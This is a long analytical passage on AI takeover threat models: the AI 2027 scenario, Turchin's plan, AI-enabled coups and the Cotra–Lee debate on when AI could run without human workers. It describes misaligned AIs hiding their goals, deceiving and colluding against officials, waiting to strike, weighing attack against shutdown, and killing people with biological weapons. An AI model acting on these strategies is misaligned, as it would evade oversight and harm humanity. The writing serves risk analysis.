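Secrecy wouldn't solve this problem for long. If each robot draws a kilowatt, as Binder assumes, 100 million robots would need 100 gigawatts, about the output of 100 large nuclear reactors. They would also need mines, steelworks and transport, so Lee's objections to a secret army apply even more strongly to a secret economy. A million robots would need only one reactor's output, which an AI could more easily disguise as an ordinary business's power use, but so few robots couldn't replace the supply chains that made them.

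People trying to stop an AI could halt its industrial growth without destroying all its machines. In the example with one good, 100 machines become 170 in a year. If attackers destroy 30 during that year, the stock grows to only 140 and takes about two years to double. If they destroy 70, it doesn't grow. Destroying 70% of a country's industry would take a major war, but the AI's industry would be small early on. Attackers could do more damage by targeting plants that make essential parts, since losing one can stop many others. An AI could defend its factories with armed robots, but those robots couldn't build machines while on guard.

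The AI would do better to expand while people still wanted its robots. Binder thinks a ban would be very hard to maintain, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than one that didn't. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. If one country refused, he writes, "Someone would say yes." In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in such a race. A government that could ignore protests and order factories to convert to making robots would be a useful partner for an AI, at least until it discovered the AI's goals.

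However, a government that feared a rival's robot factories might bomb them instead of joining the race. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared what Iraq would do with it. Competition to build robots would also give countries reasons to watch each other's factories closely.

An AI wouldn't have to wait for any of this to do severe damage. Ukraine already makes millions of drones a year with human workers, and a drone that explodes on its first mission doesn't need repairs or dexterous hands. An AI that wanted to outlive the people who now work as miners, electricians and machinists would need robots that can replace them, and those are much further away.

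The timing of a revolt would therefore matter more than its size. In the first years of Binder's transition, a general strike would leave the AI with millions of robots and an economy that couldn't yet supply their parts. After full automation, a strike wouldn't directly affect production, and people would have to fight an industry that could replace the loss of half its machines in about a year.

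## The AI 2027 scenario, in which humans build the robots

A misaligned AI can gain a robot army without seizing one if it expands while people still want its robots. Companies build the robots for profit, governments build them because their rivals do, and the AI does useful work until it no longer needs anyone's help. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known account of this path. It runs month by month and then year by year to two alternative endings, one in which people slow down and stay in control, and another, called the race ending, that leads to extinction.

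AI 2027 doesn't claim to predict the details of what a misaligned AI would do. It compares guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It describes a concrete scenario anyway, because a vague claim that the AI would "find a way" is uninformative.

### From a data centre to a million robots a month

In AI 2027, a fictional US company called OpenBrain uses AI to do most of its research. By autumn 2027, the goals of its latest model, Agent-4, are roughly to keep doing research and gain influence, and it gives almost no weight to what humans want. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this, and someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is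 to make the world safe for Agent-4.

By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising senior officials, who talk to it for hours a day. The co-authors deliberately don't give it the power to talk anyone into anything. They think their plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it gives excellent advice and the officials already want to trust it. This is a much weaker assumption than mind control. It also differs from what Hackenburg and colleagues tested, which was a single short conversation with a stranger.

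In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new drones, robots and missiles. The Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones, where they waive most regulations and an AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

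Kokotajlo described some of the practical steps in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A rich AI company would buy car factories or partner with their owners, because robots and cars need similar parts and materials. It would convert the factories to make humanoids, mining robots, construction robots and driverless vehicles, and it would also need machine tools and ore-processing equipment. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to learn to steer robots very quickly, but he thinks making enough of them would take longer.

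The precedent in AI 2027 is the Second World War, when car manufacturers switched to building tanks and aircraft. Ford began construction of its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941, and by 1944 the plant was producing about one bomber an hour. A note to AI 2027 says the conversion in the story is about five times faster than the wartime one. At that speed, three years of wartime work would take about seven months, roughly the time the zones have. The co-authors call the fivefold speedup a reasonable guess for a million superintelligences in charge of the work, but say they are very uncertain.

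They also offer a rough calculation of how fast factories could copy themselves. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet, so if it were as heavy for its size it would weigh

$$365{,}000 \times \frac{4.5}{2.77} \approx 590{,}000\ \text{tons}.$$

The factory makes 750,000 cars a year, at about two tons each, so it produces its own weight in cars in less than five months. But most of that weight arrives as steel, batteries and finished parts made by other companies. The calculation therefore shows only how fast a plant can assemble things, which is one step in copying a whole economy. In the scenario, the doubling time would be about a year if the zones had to supply themselves, which is close to Binder's estimate. Trade with the human economy shortens it.

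### Why the AI waits

Unlike the AIs in most older takeover stories, Agent-4 never tries to escape its data centre. People would probably notice eventually, and they keep giving it more responsibility as long as it seems obedient. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could still shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons and far more physical power than it does. According to the scenario's notes, an AI that wants to spread through space loses almost nothing by waiting a few years, but it could lose everything in a failed coup.

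The AI therefore helps build the things that would make a coup safe for itself. The US and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. In 2029, when both countries have large numbers of new weapons, the AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People celebrate the end of the arms race, but Consensus-1 serves only the two AIs' goals.

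| Time in the scenario | The robots | What the AI still gets from people |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | No robot economy yet | Power, chips, repairs and permission for major decisions |
| End of 2028 | A million new ones a month | Labour in the zones, materials and old equipment |
| Late 2029 | Zones so crowded that new ones open around the world | Goods from a few niche industries |
| Mid-2030 | Factories and solar panels spreading into areas where people live | Nothing it can't replace |

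The AI attacks people in mid-2030, when it finds them in the way of its expansion. It kills most of them with biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Unlike in RAND's disease scenario, the AI can reach isolated survivors with its drones and keep the power on with its robot economy.

AI 2027 describes December 2027, before the first zone opens, as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. On this account, Agent-5 wins the political contest with advice and favours, and the robots then let it stop depending on the people it has beaten. A reader who doubts that an adviser could capture two governments so thoroughly will think people could still have changed their minds while the zones were operating.

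### Turchin's three steps

The writer Alexey Turchin reached a similar conclusion earlier and with much less powerful AI. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* starts from the observation that many people find both superintelligence and microscopic machines unlikely, and doubt AI risk because the usual story needs both. Turchin therefore imagines a world in which neither is possible, and asks whether an AI could still kill everyone. He thinks it could, in three steps:

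1. It takes power in one country with human help, perhaps as the secret adviser of an elected leader or through a staged coup, and rules through human puppets.
2. It builds a large robotic infrastructure there, in which robots make more robots and humanoids operate the machines that people used to run.
3. It attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

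Turchin argues that an AI without robots could kill everyone and itself, or rule the world by enslaving people. To rule a world without people, however, it would need robots that don't depend on humans.

Turchin's second step is the weakest. The infrastructure has to grow to a size comparable to the world economy while staying hidden from other countries, which would attack it. Turchin thinks this might take around a year, and he names chip factories as the main difficulty. In Binder's model, an economy that builds robots openly, with everyone's help, needs about four years for its first doubling. An underground one could hardly grow faster, and Turchin acknowledges that hiding it could be difficult. He also points out that other AIs might use the pause to take over other countries.

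In AI 2027, the AI does not have to hide the robots, because humans build them openly in special economic zones that the whole world watches grow. The AI hides only its intentions. Unlike a secret factory, those intentions can't be detected from land or electricity use.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay, likewise argues that killing people would be easier than automating the economy, which an AI would have to do first to avoid inheriting factories nobody could run. It suggests that an AI might provoke a war to keep people automating. One commenter on the essay says people will be quite happy to help with the automation. Another notes that an AI could automate only mining, transport, computers and weapons, and leave food and medicine to humans. This would be quicker than automating everything, and people still working in hospitals and on farms might not notice how little they controlled.

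### Soldiers and workers who can refuse

Robots would change politics even if no AI rebelled, because rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to obey. In August 1991, members of the Soviet leadership tried to seize power in Moscow. Commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed a new government, which fell after four days because workers went on a general strike and many civil servants wouldn't obey it.

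A ruler who has to worry about which generals will obey has a reason to avoid the worst orders, even though a general's refusal often doesn't stop an order from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army went in under other commanders.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence without a sudden takeover, describes two ways in which relying on human soldiers and police keeps governments tied to human interests. If a government does too much harm to the groups its soldiers and police come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also ignore particular orders. Automation weakens both checks, and AI surveillance could also let a state stop protests before they grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case,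 a dictator whose police and army are machines designed for total loyalty.

Workers likewise lose the power to strike once machines do all the work. Tyranny has also been limited by the need for soldiers or police, which Quinlivan puts at 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, because a ruler has had to recruit them from the population or bring them from abroad. With robots, the limit depends on money and factories instead.

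*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help ambitious people seize power. AI workers and soldiers could be loyal to one leader rather than to an institution. A developer or insider could build secret loyalties into a model that others then use. A small group could have sole access to the most capable systems. A head of state could use loyal machines against a parliament, and a company that supplied the army's AI could, in principle, use a hidden loyalty against the head of state. An earlier book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), warned that robot soldiers might tempt leaders, since even those with good intentions would have the means for a coup at hand.

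These are human takeovers, but they could make an AI takeover easier. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. The plotters would have dismissed or disarmed the people who might refuse an illegal order from the president, so nobody would be left to refuse an order from the machines. But the commenter also says that if AIs could take over a country and handed it to the person who asked for it, that would be some evidence that they do as they are told.

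On a call with investors in October 2025, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, which is developing the humanoid robot Optimus, said he didn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had "a strong influence" over it. He said he was asking for influence, not control. He was arguing for a pay package that could be worth up to a trillion dollars in shares and would raise his share of the votes to about a quarter. He said he feared that shareholders might otherwise remove him after he had built the robots, and he complained about two advisory firms that had recommended voting against the package. Shareholders approved it two weeks later with more than 75% of the vote. One of the package's targets is the delivery of a million robots.

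Musk was talking about a commercial product that barely existed, and "army" may have been a joke or a sales pitch. He still treated the power to dismiss him as a danger, though it gives everyone else one of the few ordinary checks on whoever directs a fleet of that size. Neither Musk nor any other shareholder could use their shares to control the robots if the robots' software had goals of its own.

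Governments could decide to keep the human check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces, because it has more to fear from machines that pursue military goals without compassion. The paper also raises the question of whether military AI could be allowed to disobey, as a human soldier can. An AI that can refuse to carry out a massacre must be able to refuse orders, so its makers would have to be very sure which ones it would refuse.

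Competition discourages countries from keeping people in the loop, since those that do may fight more slowly than those that don't. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a disaster in which no AI seeks power. Governments replace soldiers with drones to save lives and money, then program the drones with fixed responses to border violations to look tough in negotiations. Nobody at the border can decide to hold fire, so one automatic counterattack sets off a larger one, and the machines keep fighting while people die out.

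### Defences and delays

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a reply to AI 2027 in July 2025, which Kokotajlo reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. He argues that a world that can cure most diseases by 2029, as the one in the story does, could also clean the air in its buildings, detect new infections within hours and produce much better vaccines, so a biological attack might fail. He also argues that software could become much harder to hack, and that people could have their own AI assistants to warn them about manipulation.

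This is a strong objection to how easily the AI wins at the end. If one AI can cover the prairies with factories in months, somebody else's AI should be able to install air filters. The objection is weaker against the earlier chapters, because by 2029 Consensus-1 has replaced its only serious rival and advises every important government, so it would probably design the filters as well. Buterin's defences need capable AI that the leading system doesn't control, which is the condition Lee and Karnofsky disagreed about. Buterin therefore wants defensive technology to spread widely, and distrusts plans to let one well-meaning project get far ahead of everyone else.

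Drones also complicate his argument, because clean air doesn't stop them. With a robot army, an AI could try something else if its biological weapon failed, instead of having only one chance. People could prepare for drones too, but much of the equipment they would need would be other drones, which would have to come from factories that the AI didn't run.

A reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay in which the AI kills people with robot factories, drones and laboratories, raises a related objection. The reader argues that governments could leave AI research alone and keep those dangerous machines under human control. This would work if people could tell in advance which machines were dangerous and if the AI couldn't persuade the guards to give it access. In AI 2027, the machines are ordinary factory and construction robots for most of the story, and the military accepts autonomous weapons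 because it believes China is using AI to build new weapons.

Other doubts concern the scenario's pace. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that sceptics think a shortage of computing power could slow AI research, and that factory building and regulation could slow the spread of AI through the economy. He answers the point about research by saying that better researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from such improvements. These improvements don't speed up factory construction, however.

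Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looked at how manufacturing has responded to sudden demand, including in the Second World War and in Ukraine's drone industry. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. With the same speedup, production of established types of robot would double every 10 to 16 months. A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

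A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 20 times the number of industrial robots that companies installed in 2025. Twentyfold growth takes 4.3 doublings, so at Epoch AI's pace it would take

$$4.3 \times 10\ \text{to}\ 16\ \text{months} \approx 3.6\ \text{to}\ 5.8\ \text{years}.$$

The zones have about half a year, though ordinary growth before 2028 would give them a somewhat higher starting point. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether its historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots, and none of those cases had superintelligent managers. Whether a million robots a month by the end of 2028 is plausible also depends on what counts as a robot. Ukraine alone already makes close to half a million small drones a month, by independent estimates, but a million a month looks far too fast for robots that can run a steelworks.

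Kokotajlo (2026), a co-author of the scenario, reports in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that events so far have moved roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, production would reach a million robots a month around the end of 2030 instead of the end of 2028, and the takeover would come in the spring of 2033 instead of mid-2030. These dates are rough because the early predictions were mostly about software, and the factories come later.

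The forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for superintelligence was 2027 when AI 2027 came out and 2029 by September 2025, partly because METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In April 2026 he moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his own from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster progress on METR's coding tasks and the rapid spread of coding agents, which, like METR's earlier finding, are evidence about software rather than robots.

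### What years of good behaviour would prove

If the robots take years to build, people have time to notice that something is wrong, but also to get used to the robots. In AI 2027 the warnings come early, and the leaked memo causes a huge backlash in October 2027, when OpenBrain could still go back to an older model, though it would lose its lead. By mid-2028 those who predicted disaster are ridiculed because no disaster has happened, and in 2029 people trust the AI more with each week that passes without incident.

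Whether they should trust it more depends on how patient a misaligned AI would be. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that their AI is misaligned, and that a misaligned one would give itself away in any given week with a probability of 1%. After 100 weeks without an incident, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.99^{100}}{0.2 \times 0.99^{100} + 0.8} \approx 8\%.$$

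If a misaligned AI would never slip up before it was ready, the chance that the AI is misaligned is still 20% after the 100 clean weeks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far less patient, and people learned a lot from them. Developers may get more such warnings from clumsy systems. But if they train away whatever misbehavior they catch, the remaining systems could be better behaved or better at hiding, and developers couldn't tell which from a clean record.

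Meanwhile, people would lose more and more by stopping. In the first year of the zones, they could close them by cutting off shipments of steel, chips and equipment, and would lose some growth and some weapons. According to the notes to AI 2027, the young robot economy depends heavily on these supplies. Two years later, the robots produce most of what everyone uses, and people live on a generous income from the robot economy. A government that switched off the robots would make its citizens poor overnight and be vulnerable to any country that hadn't done the same.

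The warning is therefore most useful while the robots have done only good, which is also when it is least convincing. To act on it, governments would have to limit a profitable industry based on laboratory evidence, and trust their rivals to do the same. Kokotajlo doesn't think trust would be enough. He told Rodriguez that the United States and China would need ways to verify a deal, starting with devices that track AI chips and show what they are being used for. Inspectors could also count robots, since a robot factory is easier to see than a computer program, but they couldn't learn from a count whose orders the robots would follow.

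## How many humans an AI would still need

In AI 2027, the AI stops needing people about two years after the first special economic zones open. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee debated how long this would take in reality, and their estimates were decades apart.

The debate is about self-sufficient AI, a milestone that Cotra (2026) had proposed that January in *Self-sufficient AI*. She asks whether AI systems and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to AGI because the term "AGI" is so vague that people already argue about whether AGI exists.

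An AI's self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on its own abilities. Suppose an AI knew how to maintain a power station, but people still did all the maintenance. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build the robots it needed before the grid failed. Cotra thinks companies will automate AI production soon after the technology is ready, with regulation and habit delaying them by no more than a couple of years.

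Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. In his debate with her, Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

### What the machines would have to do

An AI without humans would first have to stay switched on. Cotra compares this to the way a body constantly repairs itself. Robots would have to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them, and replace whatever wore out.

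To grow, the AI could first make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once it ran out of such improvements, it would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centers, power stations, and more robots. Over the following centuries, the AI would need to find new materials as the old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from its industry, and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

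Chipmakers melt silicon in crucibles made of extremely pure quartz, and most of the world's supply of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, the mines stopped for a couple of weeks while people repaired the roads and power lines. Without people, robots would have had to do those repairs too, and such work is easy to overlook when planning a chip supply chain.

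Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked where such a list ends, since chips depend on ores, ores depend on transport, and so on through much of the economy. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of the jobs that nobody has a reason to automate individually. She compares this to mental work, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately before language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Physical work may not follow the same pattern, because language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and no comparable record exists of people repairing mine conveyors.

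### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the path to full automation into three thresholds. For any sector of the economy, it compares how much output would be lost if all the humans stopped working with how much would be lost if all the machines stopped. In farming, output would fall by 100% without the humans, because tractors can't run a farm on their own, and probably by well over 90% without the machines. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

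A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all without humans, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would do more harm than losing the humans. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise output. Chess is already at this stage, because a human partner only slows a chess computer down.

For a sector that produces 100 units a year when people and AIs work together, the thresholds might look like this (the numbers are invented):

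| Stage | Output without humans | Output without AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 30 |
| Supremacy | More than 100 | 5 |

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, their suppliers, power stations and everything else that makes and runs AI systems. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already reached it, but her best guess is that today's agents would still get stuck within weeks without human help. Adequacy is hard to check because no company would hand its research over to AIs that were only just adequate. She expects parity in research a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year.

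Self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy in AI production. A chip industry that ran poorly without humans for a year and then broke down might count as adequate, but it couldn't keep an AI going. Supremacy in production would go far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by that stage every country would depend on a fully automated military, and that AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

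Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Cotra's median dates for parity as early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production. A sector reaches adequacy before parity, so she probably expects barely self-sufficient AI before mid-2032, well within her ten years. The post's own medians are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a stricter version of production parity that includes winning wars.

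Between those dates, AIs would contribute more to AI research than all human researchers, but people would still contribute more than AIs to supplying chips and electricity. An extremely capable AI would therefore depend on human technicians for about two and a half years on Cotra's dates, or nearly four on the others. The wait could be shorter. Redwood Research points out that subtracting one median from another tends to exaggerate the gap, because each forecast allows for some chance of a very long delay.

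Cotra expects a short gap because AIs produced by automated research should be able to learn new skills, including controlling robots, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mostly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. Lee doubts that either part would be quick.

### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and never write down, so an AI that killed those people would lose it.

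Sometimes experts don't know what makes a process work. In the 2000s, the US government needed more of a classified material code-named Fogbank to refurbish nuclear warheads, but production had stopped years earlier and most of the people involved had left. Engineers rebuilt the process and got poor results until they discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The original workers had never realised this, so an AI that had recorded everything they said would have missed it too. But the engineers solved the problem by experimenting, which took years rather than decades.

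Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating skilled chip workers is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply depends on how much companies have to gain. Collier suggested that a chip factory that ran by itself would be hugely valuable, since shortages of trained people have held back factory building in the United States. Lee asked whether the workers are what slows a factory down. He suspects that the routine tasks are already automated and that people are mainly there to fix machines, including on the night shift, which requires very specific skills. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced ones, can supply,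 so there will be strong pressure to build more factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he thinks this unwritten expertise may be the hardest thing to move to a new factory. If so, companies have a strong incentive to teach it to AIs but might still find it difficult.

Cotra's second reply doesn't require anyone's cooperation, but physical experiments take time. A wafer spends around three months in an advanced chip factory, so an AI that had to see the finished chip to find its mistake would get about four attempts a year, although it could test many variations in each. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues more broadly that systems such as self-driving cars have to encounter failures in the real world to learn from them. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. An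 AI that had killed everyone wouldn't need volunteers, but it would still have to wait for results while its existing chips wore out.

### The last 1% of the job

Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. The remaining work is spread around the world. For example, someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. If a mine in Chile produces something essential and its machines need a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be at the mine.

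Even one person per site adds up quickly. A week has 168 hours, so keeping someone on duty all the time takes at least four people working 40 hours each. If an AI's supply chain included 100,000 mines, factories, power stations, ports and other sites, it would need

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{168}{40} = 420{,}000\ \text{people}.$$

Many sites could manage with a travelling crew, which would reduce the number of people needed. But these people would need food, transport and medical care, which would require more people unless machines provided those too.

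Cotra thinks an AI civilisation might eventually need millions of robots but only thousands of humans, who would do the odd jobs left in otherwise automated factories and mines. These workers wouldn't need special training, because the AI could watch through cameras on their heads and instruct them through earpieces. Lee doesn't find a number in the thousands plausible, but isn't sure whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

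The number of robots needed also affects how reliable they have to be. Lee concedes that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use robots that broke down once a week and keep repairing or replacing them, at about 140 repairs a day. Ten million such robots would need 1.4 million repairs a day, and the robots doing the repairs would break down as well.

Lee also suggests that some human abilities, such as healing a cut finger or working for decades, may depend on biology. We have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but we can't build anything that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Matching the human body might likewise take a completely different technology and decades of research. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory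 demonstration, before anyone starts to manufacture it.

Cotra reaches the opposite conclusion because a new technology might be possible. A superintelligence might develop microscopic machines like those Yudkowsky and Soares describe without building a good humanoid robot. The AI in her scenario would be doing the research that Brooks's estimate covers, and nobody has measured how much it could speed that research up.

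### From tens of millions to thousands

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, though neither claims to have calculated the number. It should fall as automation spreads, and an AI trying to take over would then need fewer people on its side.

The world has about 5 billion working-age people, so the share that an AI would have to persuade, pay or coerce changes enormously:

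| People the AI needs | Share of working-age people | About as many as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 in 250 | Everyone in Chile |
| 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | The staff of one of the largest companies |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | The staff of TSMC |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 | A small town |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5 million | A large secondary school |

If an AI needed 20 million human helpers, it could not recruit them all in secret. It would have to govern them openly or keep them from learning what they were working for. A small number of coerced people and willing defectors would be enough if it needed only a thousand, which is why Cotra wants to know whether the number is a million, 100,000 or 1,000. Even if enough people were willing to help, most of them might live too far from the mines where the AI needed workers.

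The power human workers had over an AI would depend on their skills as well as their number. A thousand chip engineers could stop an AI by refusing to work, because it couldn't easily replace them. The same number of people who only followed instructions through an earpiece would have much less power, since almost anyone could take their place.

### Would killing everyone also kill the AI?

An AI that still needs tens of millions of people would destroy itself by killing everyone. AI Impacts makes this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth falls over dead in the same second. The electricity grid would fail without the people who run and repair it. AI chips last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for replacing them is among the most complicated in the world, with a few key companies at each step.

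AI Impacts accepts that an AI might be able to do all of this work itself, but the AI couldn't be sure until it had tried. Having robots as dexterous as people wouldn't be enough to make it sure, because most people have that dexterity and still can't repair a lithography machine. The AI could practise beforehand, but people would notice it making its own chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. AI Impacts therefore thinks that killing everyone without such a test would be an unacceptable risk for an AI with long-term goals.

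*One does not simply replace the humans* adds that escaping onto ordinary computers wouldn't help an AI much, because a network of hijacked office PCs can't do the work of a data centre full of AI chips. It concludes that an AI would do better to cooperate with humans, and that the years it needed to build its own industry would give other AIs time to develop, some of which might protect people. A commenter replies that an unfriendly AI would also cooperate while that was useful, and would check at every step whether it could now manage without humans.

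Several commenters on the LessWrong essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* object that it underestimates the AI. One argues that an AI able to kill everyone without warning would probably have foreseen the problem and made itself independent of humans first. Another expects the quickest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. This commenter thinks the AI might also find a much simpler way to make chips, or own enough automated industry to have years to learn how to repair and expand it.

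The AI might not need a complete chip industry for a long time, because it would inherit everything people had left behind. If it ran a tenth of the world's AI chips and stored the rest, a working life of six years per chip would give it about sixty years of computing, provided that stored chips lasted that long. A small part of the stock would be plenty to think with. Ten thousand chips at 10^15 FLOP per second each could run

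$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 10^{15}}{10^{14}} = 100{,}000\ \text{copies}$$

at Karnofsky's figure for one copy. At about a kilowatt per chip, they would use 10 megawatts, which a solar farm with 50 megawatts of panels could supply on average, though it would need large batteries for the night. Solar panels commonly last 25 years or more. The AI could also choose slower but simpler manufacturing methods. Electron-beam machines, for example, can draw very fine chip patterns without the most complicated lithography equipment, but they take far too long for commercial mass production.

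This reply is fairly convincing about computing but much less convincing about robots. The AI would need robots that can handle cables and tools to connect its chips to the solar farm before the grid failed. After that, the robots would have to repair each other, or build new ones from salvaged parts, faster than they broke down. If each generation of salvaged robots was a little clumsier than the last, the AI would run out of working robots long before it ran out of chips. A few thousand good robots might be enough for a start, so an AI could perhaps survive the loss of all humans well before its machines could run a modern economy. Cotra's definition allows for this, because it requires only that the AIs can keep going and growing.

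An AI might also attack despite the risk that it couldn't rebuild afterward. Suppose it estimated that it had a 10% chance of rebuilding if it attacked, and only a 5% chance of avoiding being shut down by people if it didn't. If it cared only about surviving, attacking would be the better choice.

An AI might also never work out how much it depends on people. A reader of the LessWrong version compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In this scenario, an AI imitating a fictional villain seizes data centres, communications and power supplies, doing enormous damage to society. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the technicians, but nobody answers and the phone network no longer works. Such an AI would have to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe but too careless to see that it would suffer from the damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were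 both capable and careless, though on a vastly smaller scale.

### Ruling people instead of replacing them

Dependence on humans restrains an AI only if the AI knows about it and wants to last:

| Kind of AI | Severe damage | Takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to last and knows it needs people | Must spare the people and industries that maintain it | Possible if people keep working | Has to wait until it can replace them |
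| Wants to last but misjudges what it needs | Possible | Possible, but it may soon fail | Possible in principle, but its power may fail before everyone is dead |
| Doesn't care whether it lasts | Possible | It has little reason to want one | Possible in principle, with the same time limit |

AI Impacts notes that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to gather power or kill everyone. But some humans kill others and then themselves, so a lack of interest in survival doesn't make an AI safe. *One does not simply replace the humans* describes the worst case as an AI that doesn't want to survive, though it points out that some people might live through the attack and the AI wouldn't be there to check. RAND's researchers also raised this problem.

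An AI that wants to last could take over while people still maintained it. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep robust control of the world while depending on humans for important physical tasks. Lee thinks an AI could in theory use cameras and earpieces to run a whole society of people a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably. He doesn't think people would put up with it, or at least hopes they wouldn't.

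People have put up with something similar under force. By the summer of 1944, Germany had more than 7 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war working in its economy, most of them against their will. They worked less productively than free workers, and some sabotaged what they made, but the factories kept running. Germany used soldiers, police and camp guards to hold them there. At Quinlivan's ratio of 20 guards per 1,000 people, an AI would need 400,000 guards for 20 million workers, and more to control their families. An AI limited to digital actions would have to get those guards from the same population or find another way to make people work.

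The AI might not need force to keep people working if life continued more or less as before. Most power-station workers would keep going to work whoever ran the government, because they have families to feed and a blackout would hurt their neighbours. A strike against the AI would also cut electricity to hospitals and water pumps, so the strikers would have to persuade everyone else that the suffering was worth it. The workers would still have power over the AI, as Berlin's workers had over the coup leaders in 1920, and this would give the AI a reason to automate their jobs.

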